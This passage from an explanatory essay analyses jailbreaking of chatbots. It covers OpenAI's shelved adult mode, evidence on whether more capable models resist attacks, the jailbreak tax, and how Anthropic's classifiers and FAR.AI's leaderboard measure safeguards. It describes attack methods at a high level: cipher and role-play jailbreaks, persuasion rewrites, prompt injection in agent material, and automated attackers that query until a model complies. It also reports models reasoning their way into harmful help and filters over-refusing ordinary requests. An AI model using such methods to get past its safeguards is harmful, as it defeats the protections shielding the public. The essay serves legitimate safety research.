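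The announcement caused an uproar that Altman had not expected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, says Altman defended the plan defiantly. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that he also insisted the new mode would provide erotica without turning ChatGPT into a porn generator, and gives the first quarter of 2026 as the expected launch date.

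Some users had expected it sooner. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one complained that ChatGPT had ruled out ever allowing explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. This isn't evidence that OpenAI had broken a promise, because the rules had not yet changed and a chat model is a poor guide to its maker's plans. But a user might understandably try a jailbreak when the head of the company had described the content as acceptable for adults and the product still refused to write it.

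OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to resistance from staff, investors and advisers. Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and investors thought the risk to the company's reputation was too large for the potential revenue, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report that draws on the *Financial Times*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it first wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content, according to the Brazilian newspaper column Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de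 conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

This is a problem for the second part of Altman's argument, that a company can give people most of the control they want. OpenAI's reasons for refusing erotica concerned its reputation, its investors and effects on users that it didn't yet understand, and had little to do with the red lines. The Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm. While Apple could add widgets to the iPhone without upsetting its shareholders, a chat company has to consider how each new permission will look in the news, so it may refuse many harmless requests.

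### Rules that depend on who is asking

The age checks that OpenAI developed led instead to stricter rules, which it introduced in August 2026 for every user it could identify as under 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the version for these users avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. OpenAI enrols teenagers automatically, using software that estimates a person's age from how they use ChatGPT.

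These age estimates will sometimes be wrong. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, that adult gets refusals OpenAI never intended for adults and has a new reason to try to get around them. A teenager who wants romantic role-play also has a new reason, and OpenAI can't allow it without defeating the purpose of the rules. Setting different rules for different people can therefore loosen a product for most adults and still give others a new motive to jailbreak it.

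The Spec allows for this kind of variation. Root rules apply to everyone, but OpenAI can change system-level rules according to the product or the user's characteristics, such as age. The same reasoning applies to professional work. A security tester who asks how to exploit a network flaw may need the answer for a legitimate job, while an anonymous stranger with the same question might be planning an attack. If the company has checked who the tester is, it can answer the tester and refuse the stranger. Anthropic has done something similar by restricting Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

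Identity checks are more promising for Altman's argument than a general loosening of the rules, because they can give professionals the help they want without giving it to everybody. But they only work if people are willing to identify themselves. Many professionals would do so for work, but a hobbyist might not. People who want erotica have more reason to refuse, since they would be linking their names to something they would probably prefer to keep private. Altman told Cowen that conversations with an AI should have the same legal protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, and that they did not have it yet. Until they do, some adults may prefer a jailbreak to an identity check.

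An identity check also shows only who someone is. A verified security professional could misuse the answers or lose control of the account, so the company still has to monitor what verified users do with their access.

### Whether jailbreaking fell

The Model Spec doesn't settle this question, because it describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and has no data on what users do. The reports on the adult mode don't include figures for jailbreaking before and after it either. OpenAI could use its logs to measure the share of active accounts that tried to get around a refusal each month, broken down by what they were asking for.

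Sorting the attempts is important because their total would fall by definition whenever OpenAI permitted something new, but would also fall if jailbreaks became so unreliable that people gave up. To tell these apart, a researcher could compare, over the same period, requests that OpenAI had started to permit with requests it still refused. If the prediction is right, people who wanted the newly permitted thing should stop using jailbreaks altogether, instead of moving on to the next forbidden one. If jailbreaks had only become less reliable, attempts of both kinds should fall together.

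Altman's prediction can also be tested in reverse, because OpenAI tightened its rules on role-play and fiction in the summer of 2025. If he was right, attempts to get round refusals on those subjects should then have risen, while attempts to get help with weapons should have stayed about the same. A rise in only the first kind would be good evidence for his prediction, because the newly restricted users would have had no other obvious reason to start. No rise would suggest that most people accept a refusal or go elsewhere.

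Users who want content that ChatGPT refuses to produce can use other models. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which is known for its "Spicy mode" and less strict guardrails. Other people download models whose refusals have been removed. If someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT for erotica switches to one of these alternatives, ChatGPT's logs will contain one fewer jailbreaker, even though OpenAI did not provide what that person wanted. Altman's prediction might then come true across the whole market because of other companies' rules.

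### Grok and the people in the pictures

Grok also shows that a product can do more harm while its users need fewer jailbreaks. In 2025 people used it to make fake sexual images of real people, including children, and AFP describes the reaction as global condemnation. It isn't clear how many of these users were refused first, but when a product's guardrails allow such a request, the user doesn't need a jailbreak. A count of jailbreaks would miss the resulting image, and the count would be zero for a chatbot that refused nothing.

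The Grok case and the erotica that OpenAI planned both involve sexual content and looser rules, but the people in the Grok pictures had not consented. The main worries about written erotica for adults are that the user might become too attached to a chatbot or turn out to be a minor. Age checks and mental health protections are aimed at those risks. They don't protect a woman whose photograph a stranger has uploaded, since the stranger may well be a mentally healthy adult. A developer who permits or forbids all sexual content will get one of these two cases wrong.

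Looser rules can also allow harm that a refusal would have prevented. Most people who get a refusal probably don't spend long looking for a way around it, so refusals stop people who are idly curious, impulsive or mildly malicious, even though they don't stop someone determined. If the product complies, those casual users get what they asked for. That matters little when the request is for a pirate character who swears, but a great deal when it is for a fake nude of a classmate.

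Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to jailbreak a hosted model in a month. Of these, 950 want something the company could safely permit, and 50 want help hurting someone. If the company loosens its rules and the 950 stop, jailbreaking falls by 95%, and Altman's prediction comes true in a strong form. But the other 50 are still trying, and the new rules haven't made them less likely to succeed.

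The change does make the company's monitoring more accurate. Before, only one in 20 flagged accounts belonged to someone dangerous, and now all of them do. Reviewers can look at each account more carefully, and the company can suspend accounts with less fear of punishing a novelist. This only works for a hosted model, where the company can see the attempts.

The 50 may also find it harder to get a working jailbreak. In 2023, hobbyists wrote, tested and ranked prompts on Jailbreak Chat, mostly for fun, and anyone with worse intentions could copy them. If the hobbyists lose interest, the supply of free public jailbreaks should shrink, just as iPhone owners found fewer tweaks to install after developers moved on. This is probably the best reason to think that satisfying harmless demand would also reduce harm. The effect depends on how many dangerous users rely on public prompts, which people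 with money or skill don't need.

On the other hand, hobbyists who publish their jailbreaks show developers what to fix. In 2023, Brockman called "democratized red teaming" one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing its models, and he expected the stakes to rise a lot over time. If fewer people look for jailbreaks in public, a developer may take longer to learn about the ones people use in private, unless it pays testers to replace the volunteers.

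## Tests of whether more capable models resist jailbreaks better

Loosening a product's rules can't help with requests that its developer will always refuse. For those, a lot depends on how hard a jailbreak is to find. Some people have hoped that models would become harder to jailbreak simply by improving. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of attacking models for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) recalls people expecting smarter models to understand a situation well enough not to give harmful answers.

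A new model usually differs from its predecessor in both ability and safeguards, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where only one of them changed much.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute works with leading AI companies to attack their safeguards before criminals do. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards.

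But some systems had become much harder to break. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert jailbroke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

That is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two models, which the institute did not name. The first attack took only 10 minutes mainly because the developer had left a known weakness open. If the expert had needed to invent a jailbreak for that model too, the gap might have been much smaller. But the institute's attackers were also getting better over the same period, so the seven hours would understate the progress. Davies calls the time needed for an attack a "pretty rough metric". The institute expects a novice to need far longer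 than its experts.

Other results suggest that ability was not the main cause. Davies describes one model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's general intelligence can't easily explain this thirtyfold difference, since it was the same in both cases. Jailbreak times also varied among the latest models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

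The UK AI Security Institute attributes such differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences and where it chooses to use them. Companies had added safety training, classifiers and faster fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks, and had concentrated on biology. Requests about biological weapons may also be easier to block, because fewer people have a harmless reason to ask the most dangerous questions.

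### The Gray Swan contest

The institute also looked for a relationship between capability and robustness across many models, using data from a public contest run by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest and its results.

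The models acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs, with tools to use and rules to follow. In one, a contestant got an assistant to reveal another patient's medical records. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and got the models to break every kind of rule in the contest.

The researchers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones.

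To compare robustness with capability, the researchers used each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The relationship had an R² of 0.097. R² measures how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 if the line predicts every model's robustness exactly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average for every model. A value of 0.097 means that differences in GPQA score account for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. The rest comes from other factors, such as safety training or chance.

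R² does not show the direction of a relationship, but Davies says more capable models tended to be a little more robust, so the correlation was positive, at about 0.31 (the square root of 0.097). The improvement was small compared with the fortyfold difference in attack times.

The relationship between capability and robustness was loose. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve to match.

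Three decimal places overstate the precision of this correlation. If it is based on 19 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when many come from the same few companies and share weaknesses.

The contest also measured something different from the institute's timed tests. Many of the attacks were prompt injections hidden in material the agent read. These succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A model could be good at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email and still be easy for its own user to jailbreak. GPQA is also only one test of science knowledge and reasoning, so it may miss the abilities that help a model recognise a trick.

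The contest's results are good evidence against assuming that a smarter model will be safe. They are weaker evidence that capability has no effect, because the companies had put different amounts of work into protecting their models. Capability will look more protective than it is if a company gives its strongest model the most safety training, while neglecting a strong model's defences will hide any benefit from its capability.

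### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI's 2026 models offer a better way to separate the effects of ability from those of safety work. The Decoder reports that the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which took the institute six hours to develop, worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including requests for multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

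The earlier figure of seven hours came from a test about biology and the six-hour figure came from one about hacking, so their similarity doesn't show that progress had stopped.

GPT-5.6 followed in July. Its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was clearly better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It completed the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly against jailbreak attempts by attackers who adapted their approach over a conversation. OpenAI tested them without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the models in its products, so the result reflects the models' own resistance.

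With the surrounding safeguards in place, the institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers again had information that criminals would not get, such as how OpenAI's classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The next generation of models performed very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares five models on a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, again without the surrounding safeguards. The table shows the share of attempts each model refused.

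| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

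GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing only those two can't show whether ability or training made the difference. The cheaper GPT-6 models are more informative. GPT-6 Sol was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused 79.8% of the cybersecurity attempts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the main tests of dangerous biological ability, but it refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology attempts, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8%.

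A less capable model can therefore be much harder to jailbreak than a more capable one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes Astra's improvement on the cybersecurity requests to new training methods. OpenAI trained the two cheaper models in a similar way.

The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI had automated attackers write the prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Albert's 2023 test of GPT-4 had the same problem. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. It also reports that all the GPT-6 models did better than earlier ones against attackers that could adapt during a conversation. Some of Luna's refusals may reflect a tendency to refuse even legitimate requests.

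The three GPT-6 models also provide some evidence that more capable models resist jailbreaks better when their training is similar. Astra, the most capable, refused the most attempts in every category. GPT-6 Sol did better than Luna in all five categories except cybersecurity. This fits the view that a stronger model learns more from the same safety training, but OpenAI may also have spent more effort on its flagship model.

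Astra can still be jailbroken. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and it then worked to block those jailbreaks. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, which had to unlock a wide range of forbidden answers with little loss of the model's ability.

### Reasoning as a defence and as a weakness

The best argument that more capable models should resist jailbreaks better is based on models that reason before they answer, such as those OpenAI trains with deliberative alignment. The UK AI Security Institute lists deliberative alignment, better classifiers and quicker fixes among the developments that came before biological safeguards improved.

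In a study published in January 2025, OpenAI researchers tested whether more reasoning helps models resist attacks. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini more computing time for each answer. Attacks generally became less successful as this time increased, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so new safety training can't explain the improvement.

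Thinking longer probably helps most when the rules are clear and the model only has to notice that a request breaks them. If a request could come from either a nurse or a poisoner, the model can't work out which one sent it by thinking longer.

In the Gray Swan results, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference for o3-mini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* concludes that extra computation doesn't necessarily help unless the model uses it to look for signs of an attack.

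Reasoning can also lead a model to justify helping with a harmful request, even when the user hasn't tried to trick it. Open-weight models did this in the self-jailbreaking study (ICLR 2026) after training on harmless problems. In their written reasoning, they often made up an innocent explanation, such as that the user was asking for educational purposes.

The researchers added a small number of examples of reasoning about safety to the training data, which was enough to keep the models refusing harmful requests. The models could therefore learn to reason well without becoming unsafe, but only if developers also taught them to apply that reasoning to such requests.

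### Three Claude models compared

Anthropic's models show that robustness can also fall from one version to the next. Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with the later Fable 5.1. An AI attacker tried two methods on each model, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. In the search method, the attacker wrote several versions of a request and improved the promising ones based on the model's answers. In the persuasion method, it rewrote the request once to make it sound more acceptable.

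| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success rate, persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success rate, both methods | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

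Fable 5 was more robust to these attacks than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was less robust than either.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. It returned nothing to 44% of attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, search worked about equally well on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but the large differences in persuasion remained.

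The models also had different weak points, which a single score for each model would not show. The two methods succeeded on 21.9% of exploit-development requests to Opus 4.8 but on none to either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. Search succeeded on 5.5% of child safety requests to Fable 5.1, down from 10.2% for Fable 5.

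Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, so the change of attacker may explain some of the difference in results. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly, whereas they rose enormously for persuasion and moved in the opposite direction for child safety. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a persuasion attack gets only one attempt and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes. A better writer could produce exactly this pattern. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question.

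The ranking also depends partly on how many of the five judges must agree that an answer was harmful. Fable 5 was the most robust at every threshold. Fable 5.1 was the least robust when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was the least robust when one or two were enough.

### The jailbreak tax

Counting successful jailbreaks doesn't show how useful the answers are. A jailbreak might make a model translate a cipher, play a character and follow a page of odd rules while solving a difficult problem. The resulting loss of quality is called the jailbreak tax. If the tax were high, developers could take some comfort, because attackers who got past the safeguards would get a worse model.

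Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang, Bao and Wei measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which they also tested at maximum thinking effort. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology, covering factual knowledge, laboratory procedures, gene cloning, virology and graduate-level science. The questions were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them, and any loss of accuracy came from the jailbreak.

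A real attacker would adjust a jailbreak to get the best answers. The researchers imitated this by trying ten ways of asking for each answer, such as telling the model to reason step by step or criticise its own work, and keeping the best result. They calculated the tax as

(accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak still did better than Sonnet 4.5 without one on all five sets of questions.

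The main reason was that stronger models read ciphers better. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that can't decode a question can only guess at the answer. For jailbreaks without a cipher, such as role-play, the tax was already small for mid-sized models.

The tax also depended on the task. Averaged across the models, it was 21.8% for graduate-level science questions, which needed the most reasoning, and 12.0% for biology questions that mainly tested recall. Jailbreaks that added more text to the request usually reduced accuracy more. The researchers suggest that following a complicated jailbreak may leave a model with less capacity for reasoning, but they didn't test this explanation.

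The trend had exceptions. The tax did not fall steadily with capability on the virology and cloning questions. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average, so the tax can be high even for a strong model.

The average accuracy loss over 28 jailbreaks also doesn't quite match the loss an attacker would face, because most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers and an attacker would choose the best of those that do. With the strongest jailbreak in the study, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its accuracy. This method got between 92% and 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers, depending on the model.

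The study covers only Claude models, but OpenAI reported a similar result on a hacking benchmark. With blocking turned off, its best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol had an 83.0% success rate, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore reduced the success rate by less than 1%, even though the tasks involved hundreds of steps. With blocking on, the same attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI improved its safeguards.

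### Why a jailbreak matters more on a stronger model

A successful attacker gets more from a stronger model because the model knows more to begin with and loses less of its ability when jailbroken. Suppose a weaker model answers 60% of expert questions correctly and a stronger one answers 90%. If jailbreaking reduces the weaker model's score as much as it reduced Haiku 4.5's on average, and the stronger model's as much as Opus 4.6's, the scores fall to about 40% and 83%, and the gap between them grows from 30 points to 43.

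Small differences in reliability also matter a lot on long projects. If a task has 50 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 61% of the time, but at 95% per step that falls to about 8%. The attacker may be able to correct some mistakes, but someone without expertise often won't notice them.

The risk from jailbreaks can grow even when robustness stays the same. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about equally well, but GPT-5.6 Sol was more than three times as likely to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Someone who put the same effort into jailbreaking each model would have got much more dangerous help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer therefore has to improve its safeguards with each more capable model to keep the expected harm from rising.

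OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. Serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress. A universal jailbreak lets the attacker reuse one method, so it is much more worrying than a single bad answer.

### Attackers also get better models

People who look for jailbreaks can also use AI, and their tools improve along with the models they attack. Franco used an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and no human expert, to produce more than 3,000 confirmed harmful answers from the three Claude models. Successful searches usually took only one or two rounds of rewriting. The UK institute's red team also automates much of its work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model refused and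 the team used its own algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it complied.

Developers benefit from the same tools. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it used automated attackers to help train the GPT-6 models. Its testers also have inside access to the safeguards, which should help them find many weaknesses before outsiders do.

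It isn't clear which side gains more from this. A developer has to protect against a huge range of requests without refusing too many harmless ones, while an attacker needs only one method that works. But a company that hosts its model can fix it each time a jailbreak is discovered, and the attacker then has to find another. Davies says that every time defenders have made progress, the institute's team has come up with more sophisticated attacks, and expects this to continue wherever attackers are determined enough. A test result from a model's release can therefore overstate the model's resistance within months, even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI planned to keep running its automated attacks on GPT-5.6 for as long as the model was in use.

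## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Classifiers can stop a dangerous exchange even when a jailbreak has worked on the chat model. Anthropic described its design, Constitutional Classifiers, in papers from January 2025 and January 2026.

### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic aimed the classifiers in particular at universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, because making a weapon, like serious hacking, takes many separate steps. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Constitutional Classifiers* that someone without scientific training couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they would need a jailbreak that works reliably.

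The process starts with a constitution, a written list of rules about what to allow and what to block. In the published example on chemical weapons, the rules block help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. They allow school chemistry, lists of common medicines and the properties of household chemicals. Without the rules on what to allow, the classifiers would block many more harmless chemistry questions.

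A language model with no refusal training then writes requests and answers on the permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, disguises some with known jailbreak techniques, and has a model invent new attacks. This gives the classifiers many more disguises to train on than people would write by hand, which should reduce mismatched generalization. Anthropic also adds harmless text collected from contractors so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without retraining the chat model.

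Anthropic uses the examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the request before the chat model answers. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check at the end.

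### Testing the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 jailbreaks that testers submitted got the model to answer all ten questions at that level, and nine got it to answer more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no jailbreak got answers to more than five. Some of the best results came from exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points by including a lot of information.

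However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude's website, which made it impractical as a product. The test shows that a very strict filter can stop universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether a filter that refuses far fewer ordinary requests can also stop them.

Anthropic then built a more practical version for chemical weapons only, with smaller classifiers and many more examples of permitted content. This version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A similar version that covered all four kinds of weapon had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

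Anthropic tested these later versions on collections of jailbreak attempts, not against people trying to beat them. The thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38% refusal rate appear together in the paper's summary, but they apply to different systems.

The testers' attempts also indicate roughly how much each layer contributes. On a sample of these attempts, a model with no refusal training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because testers had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that even a model without refusal training rarely gave a harmful answer.

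### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Harmful requests flagged: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
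- Share of flags that are correct: 99 / 10,098, or about 1%

The classifier misses only one harmful request, but about 99 of every 100 requests it flags are harmless. Catching the last harmful request would hardly change that proportion. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1 in 10,000.

If a company banned accounts after a single flag, almost all the accounts it banned would therefore belong to innocent users. Wrongly blocking one answer does less damage, but some users encounter more of these errors than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a chemist may be blocked often while most people never are. Programmers using Claude Fable 5 face a similar problem.

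### The 2026 version

The first version's output classifier checked only the answer, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation before it. Testers found jailbreaks less often, but the new classifier took 50% more compute to run.

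To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. It flagged about a tenth of exchanges, and only those went on to the second classifier. Because a first flag leads to another check rather than a refusal, the cheaper classifier can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. It calculates a weighted sum of the chat model's activations, much as researchers do to measure how far those activations lie along a refusal direction. The chat model already computes these activations to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

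It is difficult to train a probe to score unfinished answers, because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two answers can share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the estimated chance of harm for that opening towards 50%, even though nothing in it is dangerous. The researchers therefore gave the token at position t this weight:

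w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the probe's score at that position, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and a higher score means the text looks more harmful. The sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and the researchers set τ to 1. A token with a score of 4 then gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe gets almost no penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless, even if the answer later turns dangerous, but it gets a large penalty for a confident false alarm.

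When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Together, the probe and classifier worked better than either did alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability here means a jailbreak that got detailed answers to at least six of eight weapons questions.

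| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Two of the paper's headline comparisons make the improvement look larger than it does in this table. The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The paper also compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in the paper's own tests, so the reduction is about a third.

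Even so, at a rate of 0.05%, the classifier in the invented example would wrongly flag about 500 harmless requests instead of 9,999, and 99 of its 599 flags, or about 17%, would be correct.

In the 198,000 attempts mentioned earlier, testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system and only one serious vulnerability in it. This is encouraging, but luck could explain part of it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none.

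Researchers have also evaded classifiers that companies had deployed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

### Four models under the same attacks

While Anthropic's papers compare its own systems with each other, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compares four companies' main models. FAR.AI's researchers attacked these models in July 2026 through the companies' own services, with whatever safeguards were running there.

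The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They used software to pick 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The test covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They tried each attack on eight harmful requests per domain at first, then on 24 if it worked on at least half of those, and then on 72. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain.

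| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Biology was an exception. The random attacks included no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and neither did the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. The expert's attacks on the previous version, Grok 4.3, had included ten universal biology jailbreaks. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3, or weaker, so its developer had probably concentrated on biology, as other companies have.

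#### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

The researchers calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on querying each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An average of $58 across 63 jailbreaks implies total spending of about $3,700 on that model.

An average like this doesn't quite fit a real attacker, who needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. FAR.AI therefore also modelled an attacker who tries one combination at a time, screens it on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first success:

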